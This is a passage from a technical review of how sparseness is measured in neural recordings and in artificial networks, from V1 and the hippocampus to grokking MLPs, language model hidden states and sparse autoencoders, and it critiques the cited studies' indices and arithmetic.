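Much of the early support for sparse coding came from comparisons between viewing conditions. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques while stimulating both a neuron's receptive field and the region around it, which does not drive the neuron by itself but can alter its response. Stimulating the surrounding region made both individual neurons' responses and the distribution of responses across the population sparser, and it reduced the correlation between pairs of neurons. The result shows that natural viewing conditions increase sparseness, but not that the cortex makes its code as sparse as it can.

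Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, asked how sparse the responses were in absolute terms. They flashed natural scenes to anaesthetised ferrets and recorded from 89 neurons. Twelve (13%) responded to fewer than 5% of the images, but half of all the neurons responded to more than 25%. The median firing rate was 4.1 impulses per second, slightly higher than they had predicted from the energy available to the brain.

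These lifetime figures also limit population sparseness. If responses are counted only as present or absent, the average fraction of images that a neuron responds to equals the average fraction of neurons that respond to an image. Half of the neurons responded to more than a quarter of the images, so on average more than an eighth of the neurons must have responded to each image, although some images may have activated far more neurons than others.

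Random variation in spike counts can inflate the graded scores of slowly firing neurons. At 4.1 impulses per second, a neuron fires about once in a quarter of a second. Suppose its true rate is the same for every image and its spike count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. If the experimenter shows each image once, the variance equals the mean, so a = 0.5 and W = 0.5, although the neuron doesn't distinguish between the images. Averaging over ten presentations lowers W to 0.09. An experimenter can detect this inflation by comparing the scores from few and many repeats.

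The choice of stimulus may have mattered too. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* calls the ferret case still debatable because Tolhurst and colleagues flashed the scenes instead of animating them. In an earlier talk, *Is the code in ferret V1 a 'sparse code'?*, Tolhurst (2006) raised the more basic problem that it was hard to say what a sparse code would look like. Without a prediction for the share of images that should drive a neuron, the 25% figure can't count for or against the theory.

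In 2011 Willmore, Mazer and Gallant identified three assumptions that connected the recordings with the theory, and tested each of them.

1. *A code with high lifetime sparseness needs few spikes.* They showed that lifetime sparseness can be high however many spikes a code uses. For W this follows from the Scaling property, since a neuron that fires ten times as fast to every image has the same W. Lifetime sparseness therefore does not guarantee the low energy use that Berkes and colleagues associate with it.
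2. *A code with high lifetime sparseness also has high population sparseness.* They showed that the two are not necessarily correlated, as the 2001 comparison of model codes had suggested.
3. *The brain maximises lifetime sparseness.* They recorded responses to natural images in three areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1, V2 and V4, which process visual information at successive stages. Lifetime sparseness did not increase from V1 to V4, as it might if each stage made the code sparser than the last.

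Willmore, Mazer and Gallant also found that firing rates during a demanding visual task were above the theoretical limits set by energy supply, and that exponential distributions described the responses well in all three areas. An exponential distribution of firing rates carries the most information for a given mean rate. They therefore suggested that neurons maximise information while the energy needed for firing limits their mean rate, which would make the moderate sparseness of the responses a by-product.

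The evidence against the third assumption is the least direct, because a set of images that drives V1 neurons well may contain few of the more complex features that V4 neurons respond to. Karantzas and colleagues cite the finding to support their statement that visual neurons are distributed rather than strongly sparse. They also cite evidence that lifetime sparseness in V1 is moderate and varies widely between neighbouring cells.

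### Weak firing and rare strong responses

A moderate score might also result from the index itself. Magyar and Collins object that the activity ratio can depend almost entirely on a neuron's weak, unspecific firing and hardly reflect the few strong responses that carry its information. If they are right, an extremely selective neuron could still get a score that suggests a distributed code.

Their concern arose from recordings in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Some neurons there respond to pictures of just one person out of about 100 people, places and other subjects. Magyar and Collins counted a response only if it exceeded a threshold, then estimated the share of pictures that neurons respond to. A model with the same share for all neurons fitted badly. In the model that fitted the hippocampus well, 7% of cells respond to 2.6% of pictures and the other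 93% to only about 0.1%. Yet Rolls and Treves had reported an average activity ratio of 0.34 for a type of cell in the macaque hippocampus.

To show that both figures could be correct, they describe a neuron that responds strongly to a small share f of images, with mean rate r₁ and standard deviation s₁. To all other images it responds weakly, with mean rate r₀ and standard deviation s₀. They call the weak responses "off-target". The activity ratio is then

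a = [(1 − f)·r₀ + f·r₁]² / [(1 − f)·(r₀² + s₀²) + f·(r₁² + s₁²)].

As f approaches zero with the rates fixed, the terms for the strong responses vanish and a approaches 1/(1 + s₀²/r₀²), the activity ratio of the weak firing alone.

If a neuron fires at 1 spike per second to a third of the off-target images and is silent for the rest, this weak firing alone gives a = 0.333. If it also responds strongly, at a fixed rate, to one image in 1,000, any threshold between the weak and strong rates gives a response share of 0.1%.

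| Strong response, spikes per second | a | W | Strong responses' share of the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.319 | 0.681 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 0.728 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.170 | 0.830 | 55% |
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.948 | 88% |

The objection is correct when the strong response is 5 spikes per second, because *a* is then almost the same as it would be with no strong responses. At 20 spikes per second *a* is half that value, and at 50 the strong responses mostly determine it.

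Magyar and Collins state that the strong responses become negligible when f is much less than r₀/r₁. This condition is too weak because the rates are squared in the denominator, so f·(r₁/r₀)² must also be small. In the row for 20 spikes per second, r₀/r₁ is 0.333/20 = 0.017, about 17 times f, but f·(r₁/r₀)² is 3.6, and the strong responses still supply more than half of the mean square. The objection therefore applies to strong responses that are very rare but not very large.

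A limited set of images causes a more general problem. If a neuron responds strongly to one image in 1,000 and the experimenter shows 100, there is a 90% chance that none of them will produce the strong response. The score then reflects only weak firing, however strong the missing response would have been. In the remaining cases, one strong response of 10 spikes per second among 100 images gives a = 0.14. The average over many such neurons is about 0.31, close to the value for weak firing alone. A threshold does not solve this problem for an individual neuron either. Magyar and Collins avoid it by pooling hundreds of thousands of neuron–picture pairs.

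They themselves cite evidence that the objection does not apply to most neurons in this region. In measurements by Ison and colleagues from the human medial temporal lobe, the most common activity ratios were below 0.1. A second peak near 1 came from cells that were probably interneurons, which fire steadily. The high average seems to come partly from mixing two kinds of cell, and plotting a histogram would avoid that error without changing the index. The value of 0.34 also comes from another species, and Magyar and Collins offer their neuron only as a counterexample, without fitting it to recorded firing rates.

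In V1, thresholds and graded scores give very different impressions of the same neurons. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports average lifetime sparseness of 0.49 and 0.41 for the two monkeys in which about 0.5% of neurons exceeded half their maximum. If these are values of length-corrected W, as is usual in this field, they are no higher than 0.5, the value for an exponential distribution. A few strong responses on top of widespread weak firing would produce both results.

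Part of the contrast comes from the threshold, however. A neuron's maximum response grows with the number of images shown, so a smaller fraction of responses reaches half of it. If a neuron's responses to 2,000 images are exponentially distributed, only about 2% of the images will drive it above half its maximum. The measured 0.5% is about a quarter of that, a smaller difference than a comparison with 50% or 100% would suggest.

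The threshold is appropriate if downstream neurons respond only to strong input, but an estimate of total activity has to include the spikes from weak firing. Subtracting the spontaneous rate, as Rolls and Tovee did, removes a constant background but not weak responses that vary from image to image.

### Does visual experience make the code sparser?

Without an agreed value above which a code counts as sparse, an experimenter can still test whether sparseness changes in the direction the theory predicts. Berkes and colleagues used a sparse-coding model with 48 units, trained on small patches of natural images, to predict that sparseness would rise as the visual system learns and fall if something disrupts the connections between cortical neurons.

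The second prediction follows from how such a model selects among possible representations of an image. Suppose that an input of 2 must equal x₁ + 1.3·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two units. Many pairs of values satisfy this, but only two leave one unit silent: x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, and x₁ = 0 with x₂ ≈ 1.54. The units compete through their connections, so usually only one is strongly active. With weaker connections, both units help represent the input and the code becomes less sparse.

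To test the first prediction, they recorded from V1 in 15 alert ferrets, aged from about 29 days (eye opening) to 151 days (adulthood), as the animals watched the trailer for the film *The Matrix*. They measured lifetime sparseness with length-corrected W over time, population sparseness with length-corrected W over recording channels, and activity sparseness. All three fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79. The activity of different channels also became more interdependent with age, which may explain the fall in population sparseness.

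For the second prediction, they recorded 39 units in three rats, awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. They argued that the anaesthetic leaves the visual input to the cortex mostly intact but disrupts the connections within it. All three measures of sparseness rose with the depth of anaesthesia, whereas the model's sparseness fell when they weakened its connections. Both experiments therefore went against the theory. The lifetime and population measures agreed, so the choice between them does not explain the result.

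Most channels combined the spikes of several neurons, which lowers at least the lifetime sparseness score and possibly all three. Berkes and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect comparisons between conditions, but that holds only if the number of neurons per channel stays about the same. For independent neurons with exponentially distributed rates, W is 0.5 for one neuron, 0.33 for the sum of two and 0.20 for the sum of four. If electrodes pick up more neurons in older animals, sparseness will appear to fall with age.

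Firing rates can have a similar effect, even though W does not depend on scale, because the ferret analysis counted spikes in 10-millisecond bins, most of which are empty. For random spikes with an average of m per bin, W = 1/(1 + m). Doubling the rate from 10 to 20 spikes per second therefore lowers W from 0.91 to 0.83, even if the neuron is no less selective. In the rats, anaesthesia reduced the overall firing rate, so some of the rise in lifetime sparseness could have come from the lower spike counts.

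Zylberberg and DeWeese accepted the ferret data but disputed the prediction. They applied the same three measures to SAILnet, a sparse-coding network of 250 spiking neurons that inhibit one another. Each neuron adjusts its firing threshold to keep its long-term average rate near a target. To imitate the ferret recordings, they summed the spikes of random groups of eight neurons before calculating the scores, and they set the threshold for activity sparseness at four spikes.

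When the network started with high firing thresholds and strong inhibition, it was very sparse at first, and all three measures fell during training. When it started with lower thresholds and less inhibition, all three rose. Both versions ended up similarly sparse and learned receptive fields that matched 250 recorded from macaque V1 about equally well.

The same happened with the original Olshausen–Field model when Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the size of its initial image elements. If the elements start small, the model needs large activities to reconstruct an image. The penalty on activity then turns off units that contribute little, so the code starts out very sparse. As the elements grow during training, smaller activities are enough and more units take part. Starting with large elements reverses the trend. In both models, the final sparseness depends on the learning rules and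 their settings, and the starting point determines whether sparseness rises or falls during training.

This reply defeats the general argument from development, since sparseness can fall in a network that uses sparse coding, but it doesn't show that this happens in the ferret's cortex. Zylberberg and DeWeese chose the starting conditions that produced the fall, so their explanation would need evidence that V1 has high firing thresholds or strong inhibition at eye opening. Their argument also relies on the mature network being "reasonably sparse", which again raises the problem of judging an absolute score.

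The reply also does not account for the other two findings. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that the growing dependence between neurons conflicts with the idea that the cortex reduces redundancy, and that the difference between awake and anaesthetised animals may be a further challenge. The anaesthesia experiment is harder to dismiss by changing a model's starting point, because it compares states of a mature brain. However, firing rates also changed between those states, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

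Results from spontaneous activity do not settle the dispute. In mice, each slow wave of spontaneous activity involved more than 75% of neurons before eye opening, 36% a day after eye opening, and 12% in adults. Population sparseness clearly increased, but sparse coding is a theory about responses to images, as Zylberberg and DeWeese point out. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex*, which models how such events become sparser before eye opening, states the same caveat about its own result.

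## Measuring the activations of artificial networks

Someone analyzing an artificial network has access to every response but must still choose which values to use when measuring sparseness. These choices affected an early comparison between networks and visual cortex.

*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) tested two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on lower-resolution copies of the 806 photographs that Lehky and colleagues had shown to monkeys. Tripp took 674 units from each of the last three layers of each network, to match the 674 recorded neurons, and measured sparseness with the same index as Lehky and colleagues, kurtosis minus 3. In all six layers, lifetime sparseness was higher than population sparseness, the reverse of the result in monkeys. Population sparseness was similar in networks and cortex,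 and Tripp traced the difference mainly to some network units that respond very rarely.

Tripp's selection of units may have contributed. The 674 units were those with the highest peak responses in their layer, which favours units with a few exceptionally strong responses and therefore high lifetime kurtosis. Units also differ in typical response strength, which affects only the population scores. Dividing each unit's responses by their mean, as Lehky and colleagues did for their neurons, would show how much these differences matter.

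### Scoring a layer step by step

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026), for example, uses a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, followed by ReLU. In one task, sparse parity, each input is a list of 40 values of +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first three. The layer's responses to 1,000 training inputs and 100 test inputs form a table with 1,100 rows, one per input, and 1,000 columns, one per neuron.

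1. Choose the values. ReLU raises H even for random values, so scores from before and after it are not comparable. A transformer produces a vector for every token, so the analyst also has to choose the tokens. Many transformers then divide the vector by its root mean square and multiply each value by its own learned weight. The division does not affect H, but the multiplication can.
2. Choose rows, for population sparseness, or columns, for lifetime sparseness.
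3. Decide what to do with silent neurons. Their columns have no score, so the analyst should report their share and average over the remaining columns. Silent neurons also add zeros to every row and so raise the row scores.
4. Calculate the index for every vector and plot the distribution before averaging.
5. Repeat the calculation on a baseline.

One useful baseline is the same network with its initial random weights, given the same inputs. Subtracting its sparseness score from the trained network's gives the effect of training, separate from the sparseness that the activation function and the inputs produce by themselves.

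The second is a shuffled table. Reordering the values within a row can't change that row's H, so to test population sparseness the analyst has to shuffle each column separately. Each unit keeps its responses but gives them to random inputs. In the all-at-once table from the first section, four units respond to the same input and that row has an H of 0. After the shuffle, the four responses usually fall on several inputs and the average row score rises, so the original low score came from the units responding together. The shuffle does not change the always-on table, because the same unit still dominates every row. For lifetime sparseness, the analyst shuffles within rows instead.

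### Dead neurons in a study of grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples long before it gives correct answers on new ones. Leon tested whether seven mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience shorten this delay, running many combinations of them 20 times each. Homeostasis and structural plasticity helped most. Homeostasis adjusted each neuron's threshold towards a target of being active on 12% of inputs, and structural plasticity kept only the 35% of connections with the largest weights. On the parity task, the network reached perfect test accuracy after 137 passes through the training data with all mechanisms off, 18 with all on and 22 with only these two.

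Leon calculated H for each input and for each neuron. Both averages were much higher in the 15 combinations that generalised fastest than in the 15 slowest. The last row of the table follows from the other figures.

| Parity task | 15 slowest | 15 fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean H per input (population) | 0.801 | 0.996 |
| Mean H per neuron (lifetime) | 0.498 | 0.857 |
| Share of dead neurons | about 0 | 0.713 |
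| Mean H per live neuron | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Dead neurons account for the whole rise in the lifetime score, so the two scores only appear to have risen together. Leon gives a score of 1 to an input that activates no neuron, and must have scored dead neurons the same way, because in the fastest combination 83.3% of neurons were dead and the mean score per neuron was 0.855. If dead neurons had counted as 0, the mean could not have exceeded 0.167. Removing dead neurons from the average for the 15 fastest combinations gives (0.857 − 0.713)/(1 − 0.713) ≈ 0.50, the same as in the slowest ones.

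The rise in population sparseness from an H of 0.801 to 0.996 is real. In a row of 1,000 values, the first score corresponds to about 50 effective neurons and the second to between one and two. Dropping the dead neurons from the rows lowers the second score only to about 0.99.

In the fastest combination, the remaining neurons were not selective. Their mean H was about 0.13, and each was active on roughly 82% of inputs. Leon also measured overlap for pairs of inputs, dividing the number of neurons that both inputs activated by the number that at least one activated. The average was 0.943 for inputs with the same label and 0.932 for inputs with different labels. The network therefore used nearly the same neurons for every input, and the information must lie mostly in how strongly they responded. A reader who saw only a high population score might have concluded that each input activated its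 own small group of neurons.

In Leon's other task, the inputs come from four clusters in a 40,000-dimensional space, and each label covers two clusters. Few or no neurons died, so the lifetime scores are easier to interpret.

| Four-cluster task | H per input | H per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *All connections kept, threshold modulation off* | | |
| Homeostasis on | 0.829 | 0.747 |
| Homeostasis off | 0.392 | 0.300 |
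| *35% of connections kept, homeostasis on* | | |
| Gain modulation on | 0.847 | 0.735 |
| Gain modulation off | 0.709 | 0.744 |

Homeostasis moved both scores in the same direction, partly by design, since pushing every neuron towards 12% activity makes both rows and columns sparser. Turning off gain modulation, which multiplies each neuron's response by a factor that depends on the input, lowered the score per input by 0.138 but raised the score per neuron by 0.009, possibly because the neurons became more similar in strength. That would make the rows more even without changing how selective each neuron was.

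Sparse activity was also unnecessary for generalisation. With 35% of connections kept and both homeostasis and lateral inhibition off, the network reached perfect test accuracy even though its sparseness scores were only 0.473 per input and 0.325 per neuron.

### Harder tasks and sparser hidden states

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* reports that the activations of language models become sparser as their tasks become harder. The study measures the last hidden state, the vector that the final layer produces for the last token of the prompt. The models are from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and have 1 to 70 billion parameters.

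Besides H, the study uses two indices based on "energy", the square of a value. Top-k energy is the share of the total energy in the largest k% of values, so it is higher for a sparser vector. Effective rank is lower for a sparser vector. If pᵢ is the share of energy in value i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / n.

| Source of difficulty | Comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
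| Level of a maths problem | five levels, 500 problems | Qwen2.5-7B | correlations above 0.89 in size |
| Rated difficulty of a maths problem | continuous ratings | Qwen2.5-3B and 1.5B | correlations of 0.13 and 0.27 with top-10% energy |
| Number of answer options | 10, 15 or 20 | Qwen2.5-3B | sparser at each step in nearly all of 14 subjects |
| Text that contradicts the model's knowledge | conflict or no conflict | Qwen2.5-3B | H higher by about 0.04, top-5% energy by about 0.06 |
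| Length of the background text | 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B | sparser in the final layers, little change in the middle ones |

The correlations in the first two rows could both describe the same weak relation, even though they look contradictory. The correlation over five levels appears to use the average score of each level, and averaging removes most of the variation between problems. A correlation of 0.23 across individual problems would rise to about 0.92 across averages of 100 problems.

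The study also reports p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for a sample of 10,000 problems scored with Qwen2.5-7B. In a sample of that size, a correlation of about 0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation, is enough to produce such a value. Average scores can therefore separate an easy set of problems from a hard one, but a single problem's score predicts its difficulty poorly.

Individual scores do matter in the study's proposed application, which selects worked examples for a prompt partly by matching their top-k energy to that of the new problem. With examples chosen this way, the model solved 76.6% of the 500 maths problems, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

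Prompt length could also explain some of the results. Adding answer options or background text makes a prompt longer as well as harder, and difficult maths problems may also be longer on average. A control could add the same number of tokens without making the task harder. The study uses the final layer partly because the pattern is clearest there, which also favours the hypothesis. In the eighth layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was −0.09.

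### How much several indices add

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* cites agreement across indices as one reason to trust its result, but this agreement adds little because the indices are so closely related. Each value's magnitude divided by L2 is √pᵢ, so L1/L2 = Σ √pᵢ. For vectors with the same number of entries, H therefore depends only on the energy shares pᵢ, as do top-k energy and effective rank.

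As with Lorenz curves, these indices can rank two vectors in opposite orders only if the running totals of their energy shares, added from the largest down, cross. Top-5% and top-10% energy are two points on each running total. In the eighth layer, the correlations of top-5% energy, top-10% energy and effective rank with difficulty all changed sign together. So three figure panels showing these indices for the same vectors are closer to one result than to three. The repetition across models and kinds of task is much stronger evidence.

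Related indices are still useful for finding errors. In one experiment, the study put different kinds of text before a question and measured the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the text was a true sentence on a related subject, the reported averages were 0.572 for top-5% energy and 0.672 for effective rank. These can't both be correct under the printed formulas. If 5% of a vector's values hold 57.2% of its energy, its effective rank is at most 0.35, which it reaches when energy is spread evenly within the top 5% and within the rest. Averaging over different vectors can raise this limit only to about 0.49. The table may use a differently scaled version of effective rank.

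*Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* gives a more useful pair of measures. Its autoencoder converts images of handwritten digits into firing rates, one for each latent. The paper reports that sparseness increased on both measures as the number of latents rose from 2 to 2,048. The first measure counts latents using a rate threshold of 1, and the second is the length-corrected W of each latent over the images. The printed formula for the first measure counts active latents, so the two trends agree only if the plotted values are the share of inactive latents.

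Each measure can rule out an error that would affect the other. When more latents jointly encode a picture, their rates may simply fall, putting more of them below a fixed threshold. W doesn't change if all rates fall by the same factor. But W can be high for a latent whose rates are all negligible, as long as they are uneven, whereas that latent is inactive by the count.

The count and W also treat unused latents differently. Training penalises a latent for moving away from a baseline rate, so an unused latent can avoid the penalty by staying at that rate for every image. If the rate is below the threshold, the count treats the latent as inactive, but its W is 0. More such latents would therefore push the two measures in opposite directions. Vector length is not a problem for W here, because each vector has one value per image, however many latents there are.

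### Trained and untrained networks

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts to study how the link between difficulty and sparseness develops. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, and fixed rules allowed some facts to be deduced from others. After 2,500 training steps, the top-5% energy of the largest network (1.34 billion parameters) was 29.60% for facts from the training set, 29.75% for new facts of medium difficulty and 30.11% for the hardest ones. Accuracy on the three sets was 81%, 63% and 38%. The smaller networks showed no consistent trend.

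The hardest facts in this test needed only one or two steps of deduction, fewer than the medium ones. According to the study, they were harder because the rules often allowed several answers to the same question. The result may therefore reflect uncertainty between answers more than depth of reasoning.

The score before training changes how the result looks. In a longer run of the largest network, the study followed the sparseness of a fixed set of training examples:

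| | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.275 | |
| Peak, after about 1,300 steps | about 0.318 | about 0.483 |
| After 5,000 steps | about 0.278 | about 0.442 |
| Independent Gaussian values, calculated | 0.279 | 0.439 |

The study interprets the later fall in sparseness as consolidation, in which the network learns to spread familiar information over many dimensions, and calls high density a learned property. But the untrained network was just as dense, so training first concentrated the activity and then undid the change. The final scores are also almost exactly those of random Gaussian values. The gap between hard and familiar facts, about 0.005, is small compared with the rise and fall of about 0.04 during training.

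The study's mathematical explanation has a related weakness. It attributes the early rise in sparseness to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, and measures sparseness by the mean magnitude of the activations. In the model, weight decay shrinks all values of a hidden state by the same factor, which lowers the mean magnitude but leaves H, top-k energy and effective rank unchanged. The appendix also states that the small transformers were trained without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain their behaviour.

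### Sparseness as a training penalty

An index can also be part of a network's training objective. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of a Qwen 3.5 language model with 0.8 billion parameters. In the simplest version, each latent is the square of a weighted sum of the activations. More complex latents combine several such squares, which lets them respond to curved regions such as ellipsoids.

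To make each latent selective, the training objective includes a reversed Hoyer index that they call density:

density = (L1/L2 − 1) / (√n − 1) = 1 − H.

The vector holds one latent's values over all tokens in a training batch, so the penalty acts on lifetime sparseness. Here a batch is 32 sequences of 256 tokens, which gives n = 8,192. A latent that is equally active on 1% of the tokens and zero on the rest has a density of 0.09. By default, training minimises the reconstruction error plus 0.3 times the average density.

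The more common penalty on L1 has a side effect called shrinkage: training can lower the penalty by making a latent weaker without making it any more selective. Density avoids this because it does not depend on scale. For a non-zero value zⱼ, the gradient of L1/L2 is

sign(zⱼ)/L2 − zⱼ × L1/L2³.

Multiplying this derivative by zⱼ and summing over j gives L1/L2 − L1/L2 = 0. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the vector of values, so the penalty pushes the vector to change direction without pushing it to shrink.

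Dooms and colleagues also subtract a learned offset from each latent before calculating its density. A latent with values [5, 5, 5, 9] has a density of 0.92 without an offset but 0 with an offset of 5. Low density therefore means that the values stay close to a constant, not necessarily zero, on most tokens. Calculating H from the raw latents may give a very different result.

A low density after training isn't independent evidence that the language model's activations are made of sparse features, because training optimised the latents for low density and would have lowered it to some extent on other data too. Even without this optimisation, squaring produces some sparseness. If the weighted sum has a Gaussian distribution around zero, its H over many tokens is about 0.20, while the H of its square is about 0.42.

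Switching to W does not solve the problem, because W ranks vectors with the same number of entries exactly as H does. A better test would be to train the same autoencoder on random activations with the same means and correlations as the real ones, then compare the densities at equal reconstruction error on new tokens. If the density is much lower for the real activations, the difference comes from structure in the data that means and correlations do not capture.

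Dooms and colleagues rely mainly on other measurements, such as reconstruction error and the agreement between autoencoders. When they changed only the strength of the density penalty, individual latents matched by 15–50%. The overall structure the autoencoders captured matched by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Much of what a single latent represents therefore depends on the strength of the density penalty.

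## Comparing neurons, dictionary elements and other explanation atoms

To explain what a layer represents, an analyst first has to choose the explanation atoms, such as single neurons or the elements of a dictionary. A sparseness score can't show whether people understand these atoms, though many researchers expect sparser ones to be easier to understand. Colin and colleagues tested people's understanding directly and also calculated H, so the two can be compared.

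### Can people recognise what an atom responds to?

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the study successfully. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate an atom and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The task is easier when the atom responds to one recognisable pattern than when it responds to several unrelated ones. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary elements.

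The atoms came from two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, with 80 neurons from each. For every neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to describe the layer's responses to those images with ten dictionary elements. They then paired the neuron with the element that was most often strongest across the 300 images.

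| Network | Control for image category | Correct with dictionary elements | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | no | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50 | yes | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | yes | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The control is meant to stop participants from choosing by image category alone. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, for example, a participant can reject the new image of a monkey without recognising any pattern. In the controlled experiments, the contrasting images came from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. Colin and colleagues think this only partly removed the shortcut.

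Participants did better with dictionary elements than with neurons in all three experiments. Their accuracy with dictionary elements rose with layer depth (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests. By a gradient-based measure, the elements mattered as much as neurons to the network's decisions in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so they were not easier merely because they were irrelevant to those decisions.

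However, the choice of images may have favoured the dictionary elements. Each neuron's strongly activating images were its strongest from the whole validation set of 50,000, while each element's came from a pool of 2,900 that included the paired neuron's 2,500 strongest. Images that activate both the element and the neuron may look more alike than the element's strongest images from the full set. Ranking all 50,000 images for each element would test this.

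Colin and colleagues also found that participants did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with dictionary elements (85.1% against 81.5%), but that there was no significant difference with neurons. An earlier automated comparison based on neurons had put VGG16 slightly ahead. The choice of atom may therefore determine which network looks more interpretable.

The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that dictionary elements help. Using them gave a gain of 8.9 points in ResNet50 and 4.4 in VGG16. If the reported test statistics are a fair guide to the uncertainty of each gain, the two gains differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance.

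### Does ResNet50 have more superposition?

To explain the difference between the networks, Colin and colleagues calculated H for each dictionary element's weights over the neurons of its layer. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's elements are further from single neurons. They interpret this as a sign of greater superposition, meaning that the network may represent more features than it has neurons. Superposition would also explain why judging ResNet50 by its neurons makes it look less interpretable than it is.

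Both averages describe elements spread across many neurons. In a layer of 512 neurons, an H of 0.40 corresponds to about 195 effective neurons and an H of 0.45 to about 166.

The two networks have layers of different widths, and H gives higher scores to short vectors. The factor √n/(√n − 1) alone can produce a gap as large as the reported one. Suppose 1 − √a, which is H without this factor, is 0.40 in every layer:

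| Neurons in the layer | H | W | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.457 | 0.64 | 23 |
| 512 | 0.418 | 0.64 | 184 |
| 2,048 | 0.409 | 0.64 | 737 |

Whether this happened depends on the mix of widths. VGG16's convolutional layers have 64 to 512 channels and ResNet50's have 64 to 2,048. ResNet50's widest layers lower its mean score, but its many narrow layers largely offset this. If 1 − √a is 0.40 in every convolutional layer, mean H is 0.429 in both networks when all layers count equally. When layers are weighted by width, mean H is 0.417 for ResNet50 and 0.422 for VGG16, a difference about a tenth the size of the reported gap.

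The length factor is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, but the calculation is not conclusive. The 80 neurons came from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16, and the mix of widths affects the averages. The elements' activity ratios may also vary with width.

Both networks have layers of width 64, 128, 256 and 512, so the simplest check is to compare H separately at each of these widths. Mean W would allow a comparison across all layers, because W does not change when the same pattern of weights repeats in a wider layer. A higher mean W for VGG16 would show that its elements use a smaller share of their layers' neurons, but not necessarily fewer neurons. The effective number measures how many neurons they use.

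Even if the gap survives this check, it is only indirect evidence of superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, whose directions are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each direction involves both neurons, so its H is 0.36, even though the layer has no more features than neurons. A low H can mean that the features point between the neurons' axes, whatever their number. Colin and colleagues call the pattern "consistent with greater superposition" in one place, but elsewhere they state outright that ResNet50 exhibits more superposition than VGG16.

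Sparse activations could also make the elements sparse. Non-negative matrix factorization builds its elements from the layer's activations, so neurons that are silent for all 300 images will have almost no weight in any element. If VGG16's activations are sparser, its elements may score higher for that reason alone. Comparing H for the elements with H for the layer's average activation would show how much sparseness the factorization adds.

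As a baseline, a long vector of independent Gaussian values after ReLU has an H of about 0.44, so scores of 0.40 and 0.45 are close to what unstructured non-negative values would give.

### Why a neuron always scores 1

A single neuron has a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron, so its H is exactly 1, whether it responds only to trams or to everything. Comparing that 1 with a dictionary's 0.40 therefore would not show which is the better atom. The scores also depend on the coordinates. If the weights were over dictionary elements instead of neurons, each element would score 1 and most neurons would score less.

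A fair comparison needs a vector that is not sparse by definition for either kind of atom. One option is to record how strongly each neuron and each dictionary element responds to the same inputs, then calculate the lifetime sparseness of those responses.

The analyst still has to decide how to define an element's activity. Suppose the two neurons in the example above respond to an image with (3, 1), which is the direction of the first element. The coefficients that reconstruct this response are 1 and 0. The analyst could instead project the response onto each element, which gives 3.16 and 1.90. The second value is not zero because the two elements' directions overlap.

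| Values for the same image | Vector | H |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | [3, 1] | 0.36 |
| Dictionary coefficients | [1, 0] | 1.00 |
| Projections onto the elements | [3.16, 1.90] | 0.10 |

The dictionary is sparser than the neurons when measured on its coefficients but denser when measured on its projections. A paper that compares the two kinds of atom should therefore state which values it used.

We can also measure the sparseness of an atom's effects on the network's output. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed one SAE latent at a time from the language model GPT-2 small and recorded the change in the logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token, at 16 positions. They subtracted the median change at each position, since adding a constant to all logits does not affect the model's predictions. They then calculated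 (L1/L2)² for the resulting vector and divided it by the vector's length.

Although Gao and colleagues do not use the name, that quantity is the activity ratio a, so their results convert directly to W and H.

| Atom removed | a | W | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.10–0.14 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Single channel of the layer's output | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Independent Gaussian changes | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

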